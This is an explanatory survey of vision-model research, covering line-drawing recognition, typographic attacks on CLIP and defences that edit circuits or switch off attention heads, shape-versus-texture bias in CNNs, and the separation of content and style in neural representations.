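University of Toronto's *Visual abstraction and neural representations* compares how well five transformers recognise scenes as photographs turn into line drawings. The experiment uses 475 photographs of scenes such as offices and produces ten versions of each, or 4,750 images. A number λ, which runs from 0 for a line drawing to 1 for the photograph, sets the level. Each version starts as a simple pixel blend:

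starting image = (1 − λ) × edge drawing + λ × photograph

An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, then modifies the blend so that it looks like a coherent picture instead of a photograph with lines on top. An add-on called ControlNet keeps the result close to the edge drawing. ControlNet's strength is 0.9 − 0.85λ, so the lines have a strong influence on the drawings and little influence near the photographic end. The generator's strength stays at 0.35. The last version is the original photograph.

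The models all have the same "Base" transformer design and received no further training for the experiment. An image counts as correctly matched if the image with the most similar vector belongs to the same category. The table gives the share of line drawings matched correctly.

| Model | How it learned | Correct category at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Matching views of unlabelled images | 97.9% |
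| SigLIP | Matching images with captions | 93.5% |
| BEiT3 | Filling in hidden parts of images and text | 80.2% |
| Label-trained transformer | Class labels | 60.8% |
| MAE | Reconstructing hidden image patches | 25.5% |

DINOv3 did slightly better than the caption-trained model, so a model doesn't need captions to group line drawings by category. The masked autoencoder (MAE) did far worse. It learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches, which rewards attention to local texture, and line drawings have little texture.

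A stricter test counts a match only if it shows the same scene. On this test, DINOv3 scored 59.8% and MAE 0.4%, which is close to chance among 475 scenes. DINOv3 usually matched a drawing of an office to an image of an office, but was much less reliable at matching it to the same office. In MAE, the pattern of which parts of an image resemble which other parts stayed fairly stable across the spectrum. A model can therefore preserve a scene's layout without representing its category in a form that simple matching can use.

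The table doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the five models also learned from different images. A model that scores low on drawings may be poor at this kind of matching for photographs too, so the useful comparison is how far each model's score drops from photographs to drawings. The lines in these drawings come from the photographs and keep every contour in its original place. An office sketched from memory would be a harder test, because the person drawing it would move, simplify and omit things.

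Other work suggests that recognising a drawn object is easier than matching its parts to those in a photograph. *SketchFusion* (2025) adds CLIP's features to those of an image generator to get better features for sketches. It reports gains of 1.06% for recognising sketches and 3.35% for using them to retrieve images, but much larger gains for dividing a sketch into regions (29.42%) and finding corresponding points (21.22%). This may be because existing features already contained most of what is needed to name a sketch, but not enough to locate its parts.

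*When Lines Meet Textures* (2026) describes the same difficulty in matching sparse line drawings to richly textured images, and attributes it to networks being trained mainly on textured images. If a photographed ear and a drawn ear activated the same features throughout, matching them should be easy, so the shared concept seems to be stronger for whole objects than for their parts. Some models learn from several domains at once, which may give them more features that work across styles.

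### When a written label overrides the object

A neuron that responds to an object's written name can also cause errors. In an example from OpenAI, the model gave a photograph of a chihuahua a 17.5% probability of being a chihuahua, higher than for any other label. After the team wrote "pizza" on the photograph eight times, the probability of pizza rose to 83.7% and that of chihuahua fell to 1.5%. This is called a typographic attack. The attacker does not need to know the model's weights, and a handwritten label on a real object can be enough.

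The team measured how often such attacks work by writing a text at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A linear classifier on CLIP's features then classified each photograph.

| Text added | Intended wrong class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7 to 8% of the pixels. These rates are not typical of all words, because the team looked for texts that were likely to work. Some of them, such as "$$$", came from inspecting neurons. That example is especially informative because "$$$" isn't the name of a class, so the classifier can't simply be matching the text to a label. OpenAI traces the error to a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and dollar signs.

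A class's score, or logit, is a weighted sum of neuron activations, and the finance neuron has the same weight whether a piggy bank or a row of dollar signs activates it. Suppose its weight for "piggy bank" is 2, and a photo of a dog gives "dog" a logit of 6 and "piggy bank" a logit of 0. If adding dollar signs raises the finance neuron's activation from 0 to 5, the "piggy bank" logit rises to 10 and the classifier labels the photo "piggy bank", even though the "dog" logit is still 6. The classifier has no separate step that checks whether the evidence for a piggy bank came from an object or from writing.

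In a CLIP transformer, attention also has to move the word from the patches to the class token. Each layer has several attention operations, called heads, that run side by side. To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to patches went to the patches with text. The share was exceptionally high for a few heads, all in the second half of the network. The probes could read the word from the class token only after the layers containing these heads.

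In the smallest model, the head with the highest score attends more to the patches when an image contains text, including ordinary photographs with watermarks or copyright notices. Attention weights alone don't prove that a head matters, so the researchers changed them. The attacks became less effective when the selected heads attended more to the class token and less to the patches, and more effective when the change was reversed.

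### Vi-CD and the connections that carry the word

Żukowska and colleagues used a method they call Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD) to look for the connections involved. It treats attention heads and MLPs as the components of a transformer. Because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, researchers can change one contribution without changing the others.

The method compares two versions of an image, *x* with the information of interest and *x*′ without it. If *r*(*u*, *x*) is what component *u* adds for image *x*, the input to a later component *v* becomes

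input(*v*) = Σ [*i* · *r*(*u*, *x*) + (1 − *i*) · *r*(*u*, *x*′)]

where the sum runs over all earlier components, and *i* is 1 if the connection from *u* to *v* belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. A connection outside the circuit thus carries what it would carry if the information were missing. Vi-CD goes through the connections one by one and drops each one whose replacement barely changes the target class's logit. The number of possible connections would be enormous if every head had its own input, so the researchers gave all the heads in a layer a shared one.

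They first extracted circuits for ordinary classes. Here *x* was a photograph and *x*′ was the same photograph with the object cut out and the gap filled in. For a transformer trained on labels, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept nearly all the accuracy on the target class. The best gradient-based alternative needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. Related classes, such as two breeds of corgi, shared more connections. The test used only images of the target class, so it can't by itself rule out a circuit that favours that class whatever the image shows. The researchers also merged circuits for two classes and used them to tell the classes apart, which partly addresses this problem.

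For typographic attacks, *x* was the photograph with text and *x*′ the one without. The researchers used the circuits to correct the error. For each component in a circuit, they averaged the difference between its activations with and without text, which gives a direction *v*. They then removed part of the activation *h* that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − *s* · max(0, *c*) · *v*, with *c* = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|²

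The number *s* sets the strength of the correction. The maximum leaves an activation unchanged if it points away from the text direction. The table gives averages for a CLIP model on ImageNet. An attack succeeds if the model outputs the written word as its answer.

| Where the text is | Attack success | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
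| Several small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the correction strength that cuts attack success by 90%, so the large drop in the second column partly reflects that choice. The small loss of accuracy is more informative. It is just over one percentage point for the first two kinds of text, but about seven for text along the border. Accuracy on images with text also stays below its normal level. Some of that gap may come from the text covering parts of the picture, and some from the correction itself.

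The choice of connections matters. Correcting the same number of connections outside the circuit did not reduce attack success until the model's general accuracy fell badly, and in some settings it made the attacks more successful. In a different test, the researchers used circuits for weapons to stop CLIP from matching harmless images to captions containing dangerous words. The rate of these mismatches fell from 11.68% to about 5%, but correcting random connections also lowered it to about 9%, which suggests that almost any disturbance produces part of the improvement.

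Correcting only the early layers was often enough to stop a typographic attack, even though the reading heads sit in the second half of the network. These findings are compatible because the two studies intervene at different points. Vi-CD changes the activations of all patches, so it can weaken the letters where they first appear. The probes in *Dyslexify* detect the word only once it has reached the class token.

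The circuits are not unique. When the researchers extracted the circuit for a class 20 times from different images, any two versions had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical. About a third of the connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Connections from attention heads were the least consistent, although attention carries a word to the class token. The typographic results also come from 13 words that the researchers chose because they worked well as attacks. The word "orange", written once in large letters, fooled the model 56.5% of the time, while "projectile" almost never did. Since the researchers extracted circuits for particular words, it is unclear whether a circuit for "orange" would also stop attacks that use "church".

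### Switching off the heads that read

A defence that works for any word would be more practical. Hufe and colleagues rank the attention heads by how much attention they give to text, then block them one by one from writing to the class token. They skip any head whose removal doesn't help against attacks, and stop before accuracy on ordinary images falls by one percentage point. In the smallest CLIP model, this removed 8 of 144 heads. Accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet rose from 46.94% to 66.84% when text was added to the images, and from 74.36% to 75.00% without it.

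On a test of recognising written words, the same model's accuracy fell by 30.5 percentage points, to 25.03%, so the altered model is a poor choice for any task that involves reading signs or documents. Object recognition survived this loss, which is further evidence that reading and object recognition use partly separate pathways. Removing the heads may suit medical models better. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, added text lowered accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads brought it back to 81.4%.

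If the only goal is to prevent these errors, it is simpler and more effective to find any writing with a text detector and blur it before CLIP processes the image. When the researchers did this, accuracy on the images with text was 68.52% for the smallest model and 79.56% for the second-largest, compared with 68.76% for the second-largest after removing heads. But this defence has to run on every image, and it doesn't explain how CLIP makes the error.

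Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, choose which heads to remove by examining the features inside them. They train a sparse transcoder with a separate encoder for each head, so that every feature belongs to one head. For each feature, they use CLIP to measure how similar the images that activate it are to one another. The images that activate a mallard feature resemble one another, while those that activate a feature for some string of letters have little in common except the text. Heads with unusually low average similarity are candidates for removal.

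Low similarity is only indirect evidence of reading, since a polysemantic feature could also respond to dissimilar images. Liu and colleagues use a second score that uses gradients to estimate how much each feature depends on the patches containing text. The two scores largely agree in the late layers. The next table compares the resulting defences with earlier ones, including Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token to CLIP's text prompt and leaves the image network unchanged. The figures are averages over five CLIP models, and the three attack datasets show objects with handwritten notes.

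| Defence | No added text | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by image similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by dependence on text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

RTA-100 has 1,000 images, but Disentangling has only 180 and PAINT only 110, so small differences in the last two columns mean little. The new methods do better on RTA-100 and clearly better on Disentangling, but they lose slightly more accuracy on ordinary images.

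Liu and colleagues reduce that loss of accuracy by suppressing a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. In the largest model, the biggest loss on ordinary images shrank from 2.9 to 0.4 percentage points. Protection weakened somewhat, and with heads chosen by image similarity, average accuracy on RTA-100 fell from 69.9% to 67.7%. The method needs no class labels, but the researchers did use images with added text to decide how large an output counts as unusual.

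All of these studies measured side effects mainly on photographs. Letters, like line drawings, are made of thin strokes, so some of the heads that respond to text may also help CLIP recognise a sketch. Testing the altered models on drawings would check this and show directly how far CLIP's pathways for drawings and words overlap.

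## What decides the class when shape and texture disagree

Most photographs show both an object's shape and its texture, so high accuracy on photographs doesn't show which one a classifier depends on. To find out, researchers have made images that take their shape from one class and their texture from another, and have also damaged the shape or texture of ordinary photographs. These two approaches have given apparently opposite answers for the network ResNet-50.

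### Why texture can stand in for an object

A network can classify ImageNet photographs surprisingly well from tiny patches. BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 in which each neuron responds to only a small square of the image, so the network can do little more than add up local evidence. Geirhos and Michaelis report that with squares of 9 by 9 pixels, the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A square that size can show fur or scales, but rarely a whole head, let alone its position relative to the body.

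One way to describe a texture mathematically is the Gram matrix of a layer, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places. If *F*(*i*, *k*) is the activation of channel *i* at position *k*, an entry of the matrix is

*G*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *F*(*i*, *k*) · *F*(*j*, *k*)

where the sum runs over all positions *k*. In plainer words, from *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016), an entry gives how often two features appear together. The table works through an invented layer with four positions and two channels, one for wrinkles (channel 1) and one for grey (channel 2).

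| Image | Wrinkles | Grey | *G*(1, 1) | *G*(1, 2) | *G*(2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 3, 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both channels rearranged together | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 0, 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only grey rearranged | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

In the original, *G*(1, 2) is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Rearranging both channels together changes the order of the terms but not their sum, so the matrix stays the same. Moving only the grey activations reduces *G*(1, 2) to zero because grey and wrinkles no longer coincide. So the Gram matrix describes wrinkled grey skin but not where it is on the animal.

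Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, used this property to render a photograph of a riverfront in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Their algorithm starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to reduce

total loss = *α* × content loss + *β* × style loss

The content loss compares the new image's activations with the photograph's, position by position, in one late layer of a CNN. The style loss compares the new image's Gram matrices with the painting's in five layers, from early to late. The resulting image keeps the photograph's layout but has the painting's colours and local patterns. Usually no image matches both the content and the style perfectly, so the weights *α* and *β* set the compromise. Gatys and his co-authors concluded that the network's representations of content and style are separable. However, being able to vary the two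 losses independently doesn't show that the network stores content and style in separate directions.

A channel in a late layer may respond to a whole eye or wheel, so the layer's Gram matrix can record that an image contains eyes and fur, but not that the eyes are side by side. In earlier work cited by Geirhos and Michaelis, a linear classifier using a CNN's Gram matrices was almost as accurate as the CNN itself. This shows that ImageNet classification hardly needs the overall arrangement of an object, though it may still need small pieces of shape.

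### The cue-conflict test

The cat with elephant skin comes from a set of 1,280 images that researchers call the cue-conflict test. Geirhos and Michaelis collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, covering 16 everyday categories such as cats, clocks and bottles. Animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while a bottle texture was a crowd of bottles. The researchers kept only photographs that four CNNs classified correctly, then combined the objects with the textures using the algorithm of Gatys and his co-authors. The score is

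shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" matches the shape and "elephant" matches the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among CNNs trained on ImageNet, shape bias was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. GoogLeNet is InceptionV1, so it has curve detectors, but when shape and texture conflict, its answers match the texture more than twice as often as the shape.

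The bias depends heavily on the training images. Geirhos and Michaelis made a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this copy had a shape bias of 81%. The training and test images came from different style-transfer algorithms, so the network had not simply learned to ignore one algorithm's traces. Even after training on the stylised images, the BagNet with 9-pixel squares had the correct class among its top five guesses for only 10.0% of them, which suggests that tiny patches no longer contained enough evidence.

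### What the score leaves out

The shape bias ignores answers that match neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score, 80%, as a model with 80% and 20%, even though the first model recognises almost nothing. The score can also rise simply because texture answers become rarer, without any improvement in recognising shapes. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights and activations of CNNs with fewer and fewer bits, accuracy fell but the shape bias rose.

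The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. The test counts only 16 categories, although the networks choose among 1,000 classes. When Kim and colleagues used the full list, ImageNet-trained networks gave the shape class for 4% of the images on average and the texture class for 21%, so about three quarters of the answers matched neither. Restricting the answers raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias would be 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one.

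Some of the images also show their intended cues poorly. In an image of a keyboard with elephant texture, for instance, the keyboard is hardly visible. Kim and colleagues asked people to name one cue or the other and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. Averaging over categories also hides much variation, since *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that the choice between shape and texture differs significantly between kinds of object.

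### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test for other reasons. The transferred textures include colour and pieces of contour, and they cover the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up local evidence gets more evidence for the texture class. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

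Burgert and colleagues therefore damaged one cue at a time in 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, instead of making cues conflict. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall shape but leaves pieces about 75 pixels wide, which can contain a whole head. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up many parts. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and to remove colour, they converted the photographs to grey. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

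| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel. Training the same architecture with a modern recipe more than doubled the share it kept after the 6 by 6 shuffle. CLIP came closest to people, but its training data also differs from that of the other models.

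However, the comparison between shape and texture is uneven. Burgert and colleagues used statistics of edges and fine detail to measure how much of each cue survived their alterations. Smoothing left about 52% of the texture, whereas the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without removing it, but the table can't show how much of the 28% comes from the shuffle being the stronger alteration.

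Shuffling also adds straight seams. To measure their effect, the researchers drew the seams over unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. The drawn seams also interrupt contours, so this control overstates the effect of the lines. Even so, the additional drop from shuffling shows that the network needs the local layout.

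Texture mattered more when Burgert and colleagues tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of them. The average class kept 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Zebra, corn and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape, while one breed of retriever depended unusually heavily on texture. Telling similar breeds apart may require details of the coat that aren't needed to tell a dog from a car.

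### Whether the two results conflict

The cue-conflict test measures which cue determines the class when both are present, while suppression measures how much accuracy depends on one of them. A classifier that adds up evidence can be texture-biased on the first test and shape-reliant on the second. In the invented example below, the same network gets 6 points for "cat" from local shape and 4 from fur, and some rival class always has 5 points. Style transfer weakens the cat's contours and spreads elephant skin over the whole image.

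| Image | Evidence for "cat" | Strongest other class | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 6 + 4 = 10 | 5 | cat |
| Fur removed | 6 | 5 | cat |
| Local shape removed | 4 | 5 | rival |
| Cat with elephant skin | 4 | elephant, 7 | elephant |

The researchers also define texture differently. For Geirhos and Michaelis, a texture is a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which can include small objects, as in the crowd of bottles. Burgert and colleagues limit the word to repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as shape. A network that recognises a cat by its eyes and ears, wherever they appear, will do well on local shape in the suppression test but may also respond to a "texture" that contains such parts. Separating surface detail from local parts resolves much of the disagreement. In both studies, ImageNet CNNs rely surprisingly little on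 the overall arrangement of an image. The basic ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy when photographs are cut into nine pieces and shuffled.

Researchers still disagree about how strongly these networks favour texture. Kim and colleagues tested this with separate images for each cue, using ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as brain coral. A model scores 1 if it ranks the correct class first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. Kim and colleagues then divide the average texture score by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. ResNet-50 got 0.49, close to an even balance, compared with 0.77 for texture in the cue-conflict test. That result supports Burgert and colleagues. However, the balance depends partly on which 20 classes the researchers chose, and the two cues never conflict within an image in this test.

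A network with a high shape bias doesn't necessarily recognise the overall arrangement of an image's parts either. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches. The patches might show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model gets credit only if it classifies both pictures correctly, which would happen by chance for about 1% of pairs. Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score.

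The score varied widely among models with similar ImageNet accuracy. A label-trained transformer recognised both pictures in 23.6% of pairs, while SigLIP, a caption-trained transformer of the same size, recognised both in 77.8%. Doshi and colleagues also took a DINOv2 model that scored 61.1% and restricted each patch's attention in one layer at a time. Performance dropped sharply when patches in the middle layers could attend only to their close neighbours, but hardly changed when they could attend only to more distant patches. Long-range attention evidently helps this model combine parts into an arrangement.

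### How captions and prompts shift the balance

Captions usually name objects rather than surfaces, so learning from them could favour shape. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) tested copies of an open version of CLIP saved during 65 rounds of training. The model's texture bias was strong early on and gradually declined, while its accuracy rose. This is a correlation within one training run, and a model trained on class labels might show a similar change.

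Whether larger models appear to favour shape depends on the test. Kim and colleagues found no clear shape preference across three OpenCLIP models when they used the cue-conflict images, but found a significant preference in all three when they used their own images. DINOv2 models, which are trained without captions, also favoured shape, so captions can't be the only cause. In both families, models that recognised shape and texture better also classified ImageNet images more accurately, which suggests that a good classifier needs both cues.

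Vision-language models combine an image network with a language model to answer questions about pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave them the cue-conflict images and asked which of the 16 categories fitted best. Their shape biases ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Most were above the roughly 60% of a CLIP transformer that many of these models use as their image network. Asking for a short caption instead gave similar results on average. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

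Gavrikov and colleagues then changed the prompt to ask for the primary shape or the texture, which shifted the answers. They also had a language model search for wordings that shifted them further. In one vision-language model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, changing the prompt moved the shape bias between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. The search used the same images as the test, so this range is a best case for prompting. The image network stayed the same throughout, so its output must contain evidence of both shape and texture, and the prompt affects which of them determines the answer. Without such a prompt, the language model usually gave almost all the probability to the class matching one cue. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture class for only 17.7% of images.

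Instructions have a limited effect on people too. Gavrikov and colleagues report that participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and Michaelis told them to ignore shape and answer by texture.

Language can also help during training, even without captions for individual images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers so that the similarities between their image vectors matched the similarities between written descriptions of the classes. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, rose from 10.6% to 15.0%. Accuracy on ordinary test images also rose, from 58.7% to 65.6%, so some of the ImageNet-R gain may come from a better classifier overall, not less dependence on texture.

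### Why a painting can fail despite a shape concept

A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs ranked the correct class in its top five for only 16.4% of the stylised images. The same architecture reached 79.0% after training on such images, so most of them still contained enough information to identify the object. The photograph-trained network may have failed partly because it lacked features for painted contours. However, probes can recover a good deal of shape information from ResNet-50's late layers even when the network classifies by texture. A painted cat could therefore activate features for its ears and face and still be mislabelled, because the fur texture is missing and the brushwork adds evidence for another class.

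Misleading texture, such as brushstrokes that resemble feathers or bark, seems to do more harm than missing texture, as in a line drawing. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on photographs with smoothed texture, but its answer usually changed when style transfer gave them another class's texture. The comparison is inexact because style transfer also distorts contours, and smoothing leaves about half the texture in place.

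Researchers could examine the features behind an error to tell whether the network failed to detect the shape or gave it too little weight. If the ear and face features are as active for a misclassified painting as for a photograph of the same cat, the network detected the shape but gave it too little weight. Setting the misleading texture features to their average values should restore the label "cat". If the ear and face features are inactive, removing the texture evidence won't help, and the network needs features that respond to painted ears.

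## Whether content and style occupy separate parts of a representation

If brushwork makes a classifier mislabel a painted cat, removing the information about brushwork and keeping the information about the cat could fix the error, but only if the network stores the two separately. The success of style transfer doesn't prove that it does. "Separately" can also mean several things, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

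### Neurons, rotations and invertible maps

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, a number *c* describes an image's content, and a number *s* describes its style. The table shows three ways the neurons could store *c* and *s*, and how to recover them.

| Kind of separation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | *c* | *s* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ |
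| Separate after a rotation | 0.8*c* − 0.6*s* | 0.6*c* + 0.8*s* | 0.8*h*₁ + 0.6*h*₂ | 0.8*h*₂ − 0.6*h*₁ |
| Separate after an invertible map | 2*c* + *s* | *c* + *s* | *h*₁ − *h*₂ | 2*h*₂ − *h*₁ |

When content and style use separate neurons, setting neuron 2 to zero removes the style and leaves the content unchanged. In the second row, both neurons mix the two. An image with *c* = 2 and *s* = 1 gives activations of 1 and 2, and setting neuron 2 to zero changes the recovered content from 2 to 0.8 and the recovered style from 1 to −0.6. But content and style still lie along perpendicular directions, so a researcher can rotate the activations to put each on its own axis, set the style to zero and rotate back. The activations become 1.6 and 1.2, which still give a content of 2.

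In the third row, the directions for content and style are about 18 degrees apart. A rotation preserves angles, so it can't put them on perpendicular axes. It can make one axis carry only content, but the other will still carry both. An invertible linear map (one that can be undone) can also stretch and shear the space. This lets it make the two directions perpendicular, but it can magnify small differences. Its condition number, the largest stretch divided by the smallest, is about 6.9 in this example and 1 for any rotation.

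Real layers need many numbers for content and many for style, so each gets a subspace, the set of all combinations of several directions. The first kind of separation implies the second, which implies the third. The third claim is quite weak because, if one linear probe can read content from a layer and another can read style, some invertible map will usually put the two read-outs in separate coordinates. A more informative question is how much style remains in the content part and how much content remains in the style part.

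### What self-supervised training can guarantee

Methods such as DINO train a network to give the same output for altered versions of an image, which ought to remove whatever the alterations change. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out conditions under which this is certain. They assume that some function *f* produces every image from its content and style variables, *x* = *f*(*c*, *s*). The altered version is *x̃* = *f*(*c*, *s̃*), with exactly the same content and with some of the style variables changed. Content may influence style, but not the other way round. The network *g* learns to minimise

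E‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x̃*)‖² − *H*(*g*(*x*))

The first term is the average squared distance between the outputs for the two versions. If the output depended on style, some pairs would differ, so minimising this term removes the dependence on style. The second term, *H*, is the entropy of the output, which is higher when the outputs spread more evenly over the available range. Maximising it preserves all the variation that the first term permits, so the network keeps all the content. According to the theorem, *g*(*x*) = *h*(*c*) at the minimum, where *h* is some invertible function, so the output holds all the information about content and nothing else.

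The proof requires a smooth, invertible *f* and continuous variables. Practically every combination of content and style must be possible, and every style variable must change in some of the pairs. The output must have as many dimensions as the content, and the result holds only with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Contrastive methods, which pull versions of one image together and push different images apart, approximate this loss. Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to methods that, like DINO, use a slowly updated second network instead.

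Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees less about paintings than its title suggests. The function *h* may be nonlinear, so the content need not lie in directions that a linear map can find. The theorem also defines content as whatever the alterations never change. DINO's alterations don't turn a photograph into a woodcut, so most of what makes a picture a woodcut counts as content, and training should preserve it.

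Von Kügelgen and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data with five content and five style variables. They could explain at least 98% of the variance in content from the network's output. They could explain only 7% of the variance in style when all the variables were independent, but 80% when content influenced style and variables of each kind were correlated. A representation that contains only content can thus still reveal the style if certain subjects usually come in certain styles. When they gave the output more dimensions than the content needed, the network used the extra ones for style.

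They also trained networks on rendered images of seven kinds of 3D object. With colour distortion alone, the score for predicting the object's class from the network's output was 0.42. With small crops alone it was 0.14, the same as guessing among seven classes. With both together it was 1.00. When only one alteration was used, the network could rely on some other property that stayed constant, such as the background colour when the images were only cropped.

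### Separating scenes from painting styles

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested all three kinds of separation in trained vision models. They rendered 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings, giving 640,000 training images, and made test images the same way from 100 other photographs and 100 other paintings. They took each model's activations *h* from the layer before the class scores, averaged them over the image, and learned a matrix *Q* to give *z* = *Qh*. They divided *z* into a content part, a style part and a residual part for everything else. To test for separate neurons, they allowed *Q* only to reorder the neurons. They then allowed rotations, and finally any invertible map with a limited condition number.

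Training *Q* requires pairs of images that share one property and differ in the other. For the content part, each image *x* has a partner *x*⁺ that shows the same scene in a different style. The loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log [exp(sim(*z*(*x*), *z*(*x*⁺))/*τ*) / Σ exp(sim(*z*(*x*), *z*(*x*ⱼ))/*τ*)]

where *z*(*x*) is the content part for image *x*, sim measures similarity, and the inner sum runs over other images *x*ⱼ. The outer sum averages over the *N* training images, and the constant *τ* sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls when *x* becomes more similar to its partner and less similar to the other images. The style part has the same loss, but there the partner is a different scene in the same style. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

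Each image in the test set has 99 others that show the same scene and 99 in the same style. Saha and colleagues found each image's 99 nearest neighbours twice, first using only the style part and then only the content part. The style ratio is the share of style-part neighbours that match the image's style, divided by the share of content-part neighbours that do. If the shares are 60% and 6%, the ratio is 10. The content ratio is the share of content-part neighbours that show the same scene, divided by the share of style-part neighbours that do. A ratio of 1 means the two parts do equally well, so the map has not separated style from content. Each cell of the table gives the style ratio first and then the content ratio.

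| Model | Single neurons | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 1.1 / 1.0 | 7.2 / 2.6 | 16.1 / 5.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.9 / 1.7 | 7.4 / 3.4 | 15.3 / 10.1 |
| Vision transformer, Base | 1.0 / 1.0 | 6.4 / 1.6 | 11.8 / 2.8 |
| DINO, Base | 1.7 / 1.4 | 5.1 / 2.3 | 14.0 / 7.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 / 1.0 | 1.2 / 1.1 | 1.2 / 1.2 |

In Swin-Base, a transformer that limits attention to windows of the image, no division of the neurons into two groups separated content from style to any useful degree. A rotation separated them moderately well, and an invertible map more than doubled both ratios. DINO's neurons showed some separation without a rotation, but far less than with one. Most candidates for "style neurons" to switch off in these models therefore also carry content.

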